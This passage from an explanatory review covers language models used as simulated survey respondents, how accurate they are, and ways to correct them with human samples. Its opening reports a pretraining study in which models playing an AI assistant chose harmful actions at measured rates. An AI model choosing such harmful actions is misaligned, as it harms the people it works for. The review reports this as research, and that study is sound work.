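A model that chose at random would make the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the third model's rise from 45% to 51% could mean that it had become less consistent, not that it had learned to prefer harmful actions. It showed no rise on the other scenarios. The other two changes are more convincing. Removing text about AI made the model choose the harmful action less often, and adding good examples had a much larger effect, including in scenarios that the documents did not cover.

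Some of this lasted through post-training, which used the same example answers and ratings for all four models. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on examples of good AI behavior made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so the lean of the pretraining text did not simply carry over. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, which makes small differences unreliable.

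Tice and colleagues measured which action a model chooses when it plays an AI assistant, not its opinion of AI. A model could choose the safe action every time and still write that AI will do more harm than good. The removed text also included fiction, research and news along with any forum posts that contained the listed words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of forum posts.

The study does show that researchers can run a controlled test of text about one subject and replace the documents they remove, which nobody seems to have done for forum text. The team has also released its models, so others could give them Pew's question about concern and excitement, although base models often divide their probability almost equally among survey answers. The salary test may work better. If the base model trained on little text about AI raised its salary estimates for AI job titles as much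 as the one trained on ordinary text, discussion of AI in pretraining would be an unlikely source of the premium.

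## Simulated survey respondents tested against real ones

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask language models to answer surveys instead. In most of the OpinionQA tests, the model was not told whose view to give. In these simulated surveys, the researcher describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. Each person the model simulates is a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample.

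### From a short description to a digital twin

The simplest description gives a line or two of demographic facts, for example that the respondent is a 52-year-old white woman in Ohio with a high school education who leans Republican. The researcher gives the model this description with a survey question, then records either the option it picks or the probability it gives to each option. Repeating this for a thousand descriptions that together match the population's mix of ages, parties and other traits produces a table of results like a poll's.

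A digital twin simulates one real person using their earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used answers from people who had spent about two and a half hours on more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave the model a person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, followed by a new question. The real person could answer the same question, so the researchers could compare the two answers.

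Both methods rely on the training text. The description of the woman in Ohio doesn't mention gun control, so the model infers her opinion from what it has learned about people like her. Harvard's Ash Center compares this to political campaigns searching social media for reactions to the news, except that a model can also answer questions nobody has posted about. Relying on a description therefore assumes that the training text contains each group's opinions in roughly the right proportions. A twin depends less on that assumption, because the prompt includes some of the person's own views.

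### The first claim and the first objection

Argyle and colleagues first made the case for silicon samples, or simulated survey respondents, in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave a language model descriptions of thousands of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each had voted. The predictions matched 90% of the actual votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

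Votes are among the easiest choices to predict in the United States, because most people there vote for the party they identify with. Verasight also points out that a model's training text may cover past elections, so a test on old results can't show whether the model is predicting them or recalling them.

A year later, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) raised the first large objection. It compared ChatGPT's simulated answers with real answers from the same academic survey. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less than people's, and the relationships between traits and answers often differed from those in the real data. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period.

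Silicon samples may have become more stable since then without becoming equally accurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that ran in three weekly waves, with 21 silicon samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three samples of real people. The silicon samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing people's. Meng's big data paradox applies here too, because generating more simulated respondents doesn't correct errors in the model's answers.

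### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins based on members of its randomly recruited panel. Pew gave a language model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person, as Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) explain in *Necessary for What?*

Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the simulated twins did "a poor job" of estimating the public mood. Errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by the same team, reports that the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

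Pew has a stake in the result because it polls people and considers speaking to them essential to measuring public opinion. But it published its prompts and a full list of the profile information it used, so others can check its work.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) asks whether we should trust the online panel when it disagrees with the twins. The panel is not perfect, but errors of the size Pew found when it checked random panels against official figures are unlikely to explain why nearly all the twins give the same answer when real people disagree.

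### What a person's earlier answers add

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including politics, privacy and luxury goods. They compared full twins with models that received less information. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

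| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The accuracy scores look high because a model can do well by giving everyone a typical answer. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale, and the model answers 4 for all of them. Its accuracy is 0.89, even though it doesn't distinguish between the three people. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. At 0.20, it is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

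The twins' averages were also inaccurate, differing from people's averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues equate this error to that of a random sample of about 10 people, which is the effective sample size in the terms used for the vaccine surveys.

The team found five distortions:

- insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differed too little from one another
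- stereotyping, or relying too much on a person's demographic group
- representation bias, meaning that the twins imitated some groups better than others
- ideological biases
- hyper-rationality, or behaving more rationally than people do

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, and answered the test questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans.

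| Method | Share of answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for every person | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic description was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' results. But an interview or survey answers helped much more than they had in Peng's study. One likely reason is that what the model knew about each person was more closely related to what it had to predict. More than half of the questions used to create Peng's twins came from personality tests, while the studies used to test the twins covered many unrelated subjects. Park's participants had discussed social issues in their interviews, and the test was about social attitudes, although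 the team removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may have helped.

The extra information did not help in economic games with real money, where the average error was 0.29 with it and 0.27 with demographics alone. Twins therefore seem more useful for inferring a person's attitudes on a related subject than for predicting behaviour. This side has commercial interests too. The start-up Simile, which builds on Park's research, has raised $100 million.

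### Familiar questions, products and experiments

Silicon samples often do well on questions that pollsters ask all the time. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated result for Donald Trump's approval rating was about four points off, not much worse than a second survey of people might be. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, models did badly on less familiar questions. One would expect this if a model had read hundreds of reports of Trump's approval rating and few of local opinion on housing. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits if silicon samples fail, but it reported their success on the approval question.

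Familiarity with a country may not fully explain how accurately models simulate its survey respondents. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared simulated answers with a probability survey in Chile, which English-language text presumably covers much less than the United States. Accuracy was above 0.90 on questions about trust, though it varied a lot between questions.

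Simulated respondents also did well in consumer research. PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive tested simulated shoppers against 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated product ideas. The simulated shoppers reached about 90% of human reliability, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The 90% is relative to the agreement between repeated human surveys, and is not the share of predictions that were right. The researchers used that agreement as the ceiling because people don't rank products in exactly the same way each time. If the agreement were 0.80 (an invented figure), 90% of it would be 0.72.

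The surveys recorded what people said they would buy, not what they bought. The simulated answers also varied too little to measure absolute demand, according to *Synthetic respondents*, a table of studies on the subject. A company could use this method to choose which of ten toothpaste ideas to test on people, but not to estimate how many people want the chosen one.

Models also predict the results of experiments well. Recht, though generally sceptical of silicon samples, describes new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the outcomes of randomised trials published in 2026 "with surprising accuracy". In *Nature* that year, Ashokkumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about social science experiments.

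Predicting the result of an experiment can be easier than measuring opinion, because the result is a difference between two groups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, and a model predicts a rise from 70% to 75%. The model overestimates support by 20 points in both groups but predicts the 5-point effect correctly. However, Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographic descriptions tend to exaggerate experimental effects, so a model may predict the direction of an effect better than its size.

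### Fourteen Senate races

In Verasight's test on the 2026 elections, the language model could not have memorized the results, because the company fixed its forecasts five weeks before the vote. For each of 14 competitive Senate races, Verasight drew 1,000 descriptions of voters from a detailed statistical profile of the state's population. It adjusted this profile to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated the probability that each described voter would choose each candidate.

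| | Silicon samples | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Without their average lean, the silicon samples would have had a typical error of about 6 points and the polls about 5. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from leaning less towards the Republicans.

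That lean may have come from the choice of electorate rather than the model's answers. Verasight started from the 2024 electorate, and Democrats did much better in 2026. If different people turned out, even a perfect model of each person's vote would have produced a biased forecast. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls in general also understated the Democrats' advantage.

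Fourteen races in one national election are also much less informative than 14 separate elections, because a national swing affects every race. The test is fair evidence that silicon samples did not beat polls in 2026, but weak evidence of how far they usually trail polls.

### Which groups the simulations misrepresent

Simulated responses can be accurate overall but far off for individual groups. In the Verasight study where Trump's approval was about four points off, answers for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts the average subgroup error in the company's first study at 10 points, with errors of up to 30 for the smallest groups. Chance variation in the real survey may account for part of the largest errors, since a random sample of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points.

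*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven subjects from health to politics. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. Their accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

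It may seem odd that knowing a person's group could make a prediction worse. Suppose that 55% of graduates and 45% of everyone else support a policy, and that the two groups are the same size. Giving both groups the average of 50% is wrong by 5 points each time. A model that estimates 70% for graduates and 30% for the others has the right group ahead, but is wrong by 15 points each time. A model that estimates 70% and 60% has the gap exactly right and is still wrong by 15 points for both. (The average in this comparison comes from the real survey, so someone with only a model couldn't use it.)

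### Exaggerated or flattened?

Studies disagree about whether simulations exaggerate the differences between groups. Pew found that they do, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that four models inflated the gaps two- to fourfold on American and international surveys. In the Senate test, however, the simulated gaps were usually in the right direction but too small. Wang, Shan and Ku also found that models make groups look more alike than they are.

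Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. This share depends on both the gap between groups and how much people within each group differ. The next table gives invented answers on a five-point scale from two groups of equal size.

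| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Simulation 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Simulation 2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |

Simulation 1 triples the gap between groups and Simulation 2 halves it, but in both, group membership explains half of the variation. In Simulation 2, this is because simulated members of the same group answer almost identically. A simulation can therefore understate differences both between groups and within them.

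This doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Chen and colleagues also found larger gaps, as did Pew. The method of recording answers may explain more of it, since recording only the likeliest answer can exaggerate some differences and erase others. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and that a model picks the likeliest answer for each simulated person based only on party. All the simulated Democrats will support the policy and none of the simulated Republicans will, so the gap grows from 30 points to 100. If the real figures are 70% and 55%, everybody in the simulation will support it, and the gap disappears.

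Recording probabilities avoids this problem. Verasight did this, as did Wang, Shan and Ku, and both studies found gaps that were too small. If a model's estimate of how much a trait matters is uncertain, it may give similar probabilities for everyone. But none of these studies isolates the effect of the recording method, and Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities as well as single answers.

How models distort group differences also depends on the topic. Ratto found that the same models exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others, erasing, for example, differences in people's reported access to services. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. A researcher therefore can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking or stretching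 every gap between groups by the same amount.

### How much of the error comes from who writes online?

If self-selection in online text caused these errors, simulations should be least accurate for groups that write little online, and should resemble the members of each group who write the most. Some of the evidence fits. Ratto found that models represented people with less education, among other groups, less accurately, and people with less education are also less likely to use Reddit. The most partisan users post the most about politics, so a model that learned from them would exaggerate the differences between parties. The small GPT-2 models that Jiang and colleagues trained on partisan tweets exaggerated the difference between the parties' views of Anthony Fauci. Those models had no post-training, so partisan text alone can cause this exaggeration.

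Other results fit less well. In the Senate test, young voters were among the groups with the largest errors, although young people are over-represented on Reddit. The forecasts leaned Republican, while political text in open training sets leans left. Errors were also large for independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These people probably post little about politics, but they are also hard to predict because their descriptions include no firm party loyalty.

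Post-training is a better explanation for answers that vary too little. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option, as the post-trained text-davinci-003 did in the OpinionQA tests, would make opinions look nearly universal even if its training text represented everyone perfectly. Post-training could also make errors larger for Republicans by shifting their simulated answers towards a left-leaning default. Researchers could test this by giving the same descriptions of respondents to a base model and to the assistant built from it. The 11 open-weight models in Wang, Shan and Ku's main tests were all post-trained.

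Stereotypes are another possible cause. Training text includes a lot of writing about Black Americans, evangelicals and the unemployed by people outside those groups. Wang, Shan and Ku tested how much models rely on demographic labels by pairing each person's eight earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen person. The differences between simulated groups followed the labels in the prompt more than the people who had given the answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models' responses changed with every demographic detail in the prompt, including details that make no difference among real people.

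These tests show that models overuse labels, but they don't show whose writing the models learned this from. A model could learn an exaggerated picture of Republicans from their opponents or from the most outspoken Republicans, and only the second would reflect self-selection within the group. Researchers could compare simulated answers with what members write about themselves and what outsiders write about them, but none of these studies did.

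Events after the end of training can explain errors on new subjects, and perhaps part of the error in the Senate forecasts, but not the errors on older surveys. Bisbee and colleagues found too little variation in simulated answers to surveys from 2016 to 2020, and Wang, Shan and Ku found flattened differences in a Pew survey from 2019.

The main problem in predicting individuals' answers seems to be that demographic facts reveal little about a person's opinions. Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, but it got only 62.2% right when given just demographic facts about each person. Better training text could hardly have improved on that by much. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt raised accuracy by 12 points without any change to the model. The limits of demographic facts don't explain errors in group averages,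 though, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out if they go in both directions.

Self-selection in online text is therefore a plausible cause of some group errors, but no study has measured how much it contributes. A survey organisation could test this explanation without training a new model by asking its panel members how often they post about politics, then checking whether simulated Republicans answer more like Republicans who post often or those who never post. If they resembled both equally, the explanation would be much weaker. If they were much closer to the frequent posters, the organisation would still need to rule out strength of partisanship as the cause, because strong partisans post more and fit the stereotype better.

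## Correcting simulated respondents with human answers

Researchers have tried two ways to make simulated respondents more accurate. One is to train the model on past survey results so that it learns how different groups answered. The other is to ask a small random sample of people the same question and use their answers to correct the simulated result, without changing the model. Both can work whether the errors come from who writes online, from post-training or from stereotypes, so their success doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

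### Training a model on survey results

Unlike most forum posts, survey results link a group to its opinions, and pollsters weight them to match the population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, turned such results into a training set called SubPOP. It records how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,362 questions, giving the share of each group that chose each answer. The team trained four base models on the 3,229 questions from Pew's panel. They tested the models on the other 133 questions, which came from the General Social Survey, and on OpinionQA, whose polls they had left out of the training.

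The model reads a question and the name of a group, and gives each answer a probability. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's real answers and the model's:

loss = sum over the answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of the group that chose an answer and q is the model's probability for it. If a group splits 60/40, the loss is 0.31 when the model predicts 90/10 but only 0.02 when it predicts 50/50. The loss is large when the model assigns a very low probability to an answer that many people give, so this training works against the tendency to make opinions look almost universal.

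The next table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers for the largest model, Llama 3 70B. Lower is better. The last row compares the survey's respondents with random samples drawn from them, to show how much of the distance is due to chance.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
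| After training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that error fell by 32–46% on OpinionQA and 39–42% on the General Social Survey across the four models. The distances they list imply slightly smaller reductions of 32–40% and 34–42%.

The improvement also extended to groups that were not in the training data. SubPOP has no results by age, but training on it closed about 45% of the gap between the smallest model and the resampled people for age groups, nearly the same as for the 22 groups in the training data. Training also made the model's answers reflect the group named in the prompt. Before training, changing the level of education in the prompt did little to reproduce the differences between real groups. Afterwards, the model's answers for a group differed most from those of people with very different schooling, as in the real data.

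Modular Pluralism, which combines several models trained on the text of particular communities, did much worse in this comparison. Its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, worse than giving every answer the same probability. This result doesn't isolate the effect of community text, because the final answers came from a post-trained model, and such models tend to favour one option.

The best trained model was still about three times as far from the real answers as the resampled people were. More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72–78% of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. With the same 22 groups, that means about 80,000 survey questions.

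The test also provides little evidence of whether the model can predict changes in opinion. Some of the OpinionQA polls are older than any in the training set, so the model never had to predict what people would think later.

### Other countries and other kinds of survey

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of training on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on data from 46 countries, then tested them on new countries, new questions or both. For one version of Llama 3, training raised average similarity to the real answers from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions.

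When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79, keeping about four-fifths of its improvement. So much of what the models learned was not specific to any country, and was presumably how people in general tend to answer such questions. The models' predictions also varied less from country to country than real answers do, and the team advises against relying on such simulations yet.

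Later work has used many more individual answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a project by Kolluri and colleagues that trained two models on about 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 participants in social science studies. The models' errors on new experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's.

### Correcting an estimate with a small sample

The second remedy is known as rectification or prediction-powered inference. A pollster generates simulated answers for a large number of people, asks a small random sample of real people the same question, and simulates those people too. Then

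corrected estimate = average of all the simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people asked

Suppose 10,000 simulated answers show 60% support for a policy. When 400 people are asked, 48% support it, but 58% of their simulated copies do. The model therefore overstates support by about 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%.

The corrected estimate is 50%, although only 48% of the 400 real people were in favour, because their simulated copies showed less support than the 10,000 did (58% against 60%). This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents, so the method moves the result up by 2 points. Reweighting, as in the Xbox poll, also adjusts for who is in a sample, but it uses known traits, whereas rectification uses the model's guess about each person.

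*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Its main attraction is that the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. This holds only if the people asked are a random sample of the population that the simulated answers are meant to cover. If the 400 are volunteers from a forum, the correction will pull the estimate towards the forum's opinion.

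### When the correction saves interviews

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single survey. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error, and the margin of error is about twice as large. For a survey of 400 people with evenly split opinion, the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 percentage points.

With rectification, the chance error comes mainly from the differences between real and simulated answers. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation across people is r, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × r × 0.25, or 0.5 × (1 − r). Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.6 points when r is 0.8 and 3.2 points when r is 0.2. This leaves out the small error from having only 10,000 simulated answers. The pollster does better to ignore the model when r is below 0.5, and the digital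 twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20.

The pollster can avoid this loss by giving the simulated answers less weight:

corrected estimate = average real answer + w × (average of all simulated answers − average simulated answer of the people asked)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the real people. The best weight is the covariance of real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones, which equals their correlation, r, when the two standard deviations are equal. This weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a share equal to r², so the reduction is 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 64% for a correlation of 0.8. In the example, the estimate would be 48.4% with a weight of 0.2 and 49.6% with a weight of 0.8.

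| Correlation | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight | People needed for a margin of ±3 points, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 800 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 384 |

Without a model, the pollster would need 1,067 people for the same margin. At a correlation of 0.2, the model saves 43 interviews.

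*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) addresses the same problem for a pollster who uses simulated answers in place of people's. It gives a method for choosing how many simulated answers to count, since counting too many would make the margin of error falsely narrow. For yes-or-no questions, that number also estimates how many real people the model is worth, much like Meng's effective sample size.

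A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how many human interviews it will save. A model that predicts the correct population average for every respondent saves none, because its predictions don't distinguish supporters from opponents. If a model instead predicts every answer exactly one point too high on a five-point scale, it is always wrong, but the correction removes all of the error.

### Tests on real surveys

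Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three questions, with 100 human answers to each. Two came from Pew's panel and asked about living standards and the Supreme Court. The third, from a national health survey, asked what people had eaten the day before, and the team converted the answers into calories. These results compare four ways of simulating the answers, averaged over several models. The errors are percentages of the true average, and the gains are how much larger a human-only sample would have to be to match the corrected estimate.

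| Source of the simulated answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, best weight | Gain, diet question | Gain, Pew questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 56% | 4% | 6% | 3–5% |
| Description plus a summary of earlier answers | 51% | 5% | 14% | 1–6% |
| Model trained on earlier waves of the same survey | 35% | 3% | 3% | about 1% |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 86% | 3% | 1% | about 2% |

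Nearly all of the large fall in error came from the 100 people's answers. A gain of 14% means that the corrected estimate was about as precise as asking 114 people. On the Pew questions, the simulated answers added as much precision as asking one to six more people. When given full weight, they reduced the effective sample size by 32–43% on average.

Models trained on SubPOP still needed correction. They were off by 45% and 33% on the two Pew questions, which came from later surveys than those in SubPOP. Two questions are too few to overturn Suh and colleagues' results, but they show how badly a model can do on a new question after scoring well on hundreds of others.

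A pollster who uses both remedies also has to divide the human answers between them, because an answer used to train the model can't also be used to measure its error. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examined 68 questions on economic behaviour and judgment, answered by over 2,000 Americans and their digital twins, and 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. When given full weight, the simulated answers did not help on 58 of the 68. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 and 40 of the 133, so the model added nothing on those questions. The model was often least useful on polarised subjects such as vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, where it gave nearly everyone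 the same answer.

With the best weights, correction reduced the squared error by only 3.6% in the first dataset and 1.5% in the second. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduced it further by also using the model to decide how many people to ask each question. When questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, their rule divides the interviews in proportion to the square root of the variance that the model leaves unexplained. A question with four times as much unexplained variance gets twice as many people. The researchers predicted this variance from each question's wording, using other questions that people had already answered. The total reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5%, so a pollster could match the accuracy of 1,000 interviews with about 890.

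These tests use the original survey's results as the correct answers. The Cooperative Election Study under-represented Trump's voters, so a correction based on its respondents would reproduce that error.

Pollsters with very few human answers to each question can try to learn the model's errors from related questions. This can help when the relationship between real and simulated answers is curved, for example if the model exaggerates only strong opinions. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that if the relationship is a straight line, the related questions add nothing to the best-weighted correction in large samples, because the weighting already accounts for the relationship.

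### Errors that the correction leaves in place

A single correction for the whole population can leave the estimates for individual groups wrong. Suppose a model overstates support by 20 points among Democrats and is exactly right about Republicans, and the groups are the same size. Subtracting 10 points corrects the overall estimate. But if the pollster also subtracts 10 points from each group's estimate, the one for Democrats is still 10 points too high, the one for Republicans is now 10 points too low, and the gap between them is as wrong as before. Mozer points out that asking more people doesn't reduce this error. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, a single correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they list but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

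The pollster could correct each group separately, but would then need to interview enough people from every group. For the small groups that simulations tend to get most wrong, this takes nearly as many interviews as an ordinary survey.

Rectification also corrects only the final estimate, not the simulated respondents' opinions, so a follow-up question produces new errors that need their own correction.

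Both remedies therefore depend on new probability surveys. A model trained on SubPOP needs fresh results as opinion changes, and rectification needs human answers to the same question the pollster is asking. Neither provides a way to check a simulated answer to a question that nobody has been asked. The error on earlier questions is some guide, but it varies so much between questions that a low average is a poor predictor of the error on a new one. Suh and colleagues suggest using such models to plan surveys, for instance by testing a questionnaire or deciding which groups to sample more heavily, while still collecting the answers from people.

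## Whose opinions a model should reflect: asking a chosen sample of people

A pollster who trains or corrects simulated respondents wants them to answer as the public does. Someone who asks an assistant about gun control may instead want the main arguments or help making a case. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and opinions differ, and matching public opinion is only one way to do it.

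### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it.
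- Steerable pluralism: the model takes on a perspective when asked, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy and 40% opposes it. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every user the case for and the case against. A steerable model argues whichever side the user requests. A distributional model supports the policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in the other 40%. Its answers match public opinion over a million conversations, but each user gets one answer picked at random. Someone who asks twice has a 48% chance of getting opposite answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

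The random draw also satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If the users resemble the public, 52% get an answer they agree with (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always gives the answer that supports the policy. Distributional pluralism is therefore an odd goal for an assistant that gives advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations and testing surveys.

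Post-training seems to make models' answers less like people's. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on international survey questions, measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's. For American answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models divide their probability almost equally among the options, which may explain some of their advantage. Sorensen and colleagues' hypothesis was also about how well models match internet users, but they tested it against surveys of national populations and a personality test, so the results don't show that base models match the people who wrote their training text.

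*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary assistants may already have some Overton pluralism, because their longer answers usually include a few perspectives. Developers can also train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that teaches even a single small model to present several defensible views.

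### What skewed text does to each kind

Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy, but only 30% of the forum posts in a training set are in favour of it. A model that reproduced the balance of the posts would support the policy half as often as distributional pluralism requires, so the skew harms this kind of pluralism most.

An Overton-pluralistic model needs to learn the arguments people make, but not how many people make each one. If there are thousands of posts on each side, the model can probably learn the main arguments for both, whether the split is 30/70 or 60/40. The skew matters when a group's reasons are missing altogether. If older opponents of the policy have their own reasons but never post, the model may give only the reasons of younger opponents, or the ones that supporters attribute to opponents.

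Skewed text can also affect which answers count as reasonable. If a developer includes only views found in at least 10% of posts, they will leave out a view that 15% of the public holds but that appears in only 3% of posts.

Steerable pluralism is in between. It doesn't require information about how common a perspective is, but it does require a fair picture of the people who hold it. Otherwise the model may exaggerate their views, as some simulated respondents do. This ordering follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

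### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

Developers can also ask people directly how a model should behave, rather than relying on forum text. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this in 2023. They used Constitutional AI, a form of post-training in which a model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to give answers like the preferred ones.

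*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped write a constitution for a language model. A survey company, PureSpectrum, supplied a sample that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the company's tools didn't cover. The team excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people.

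Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and contributed 1,127 statements. The team kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries.

The team did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement's score was then

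group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

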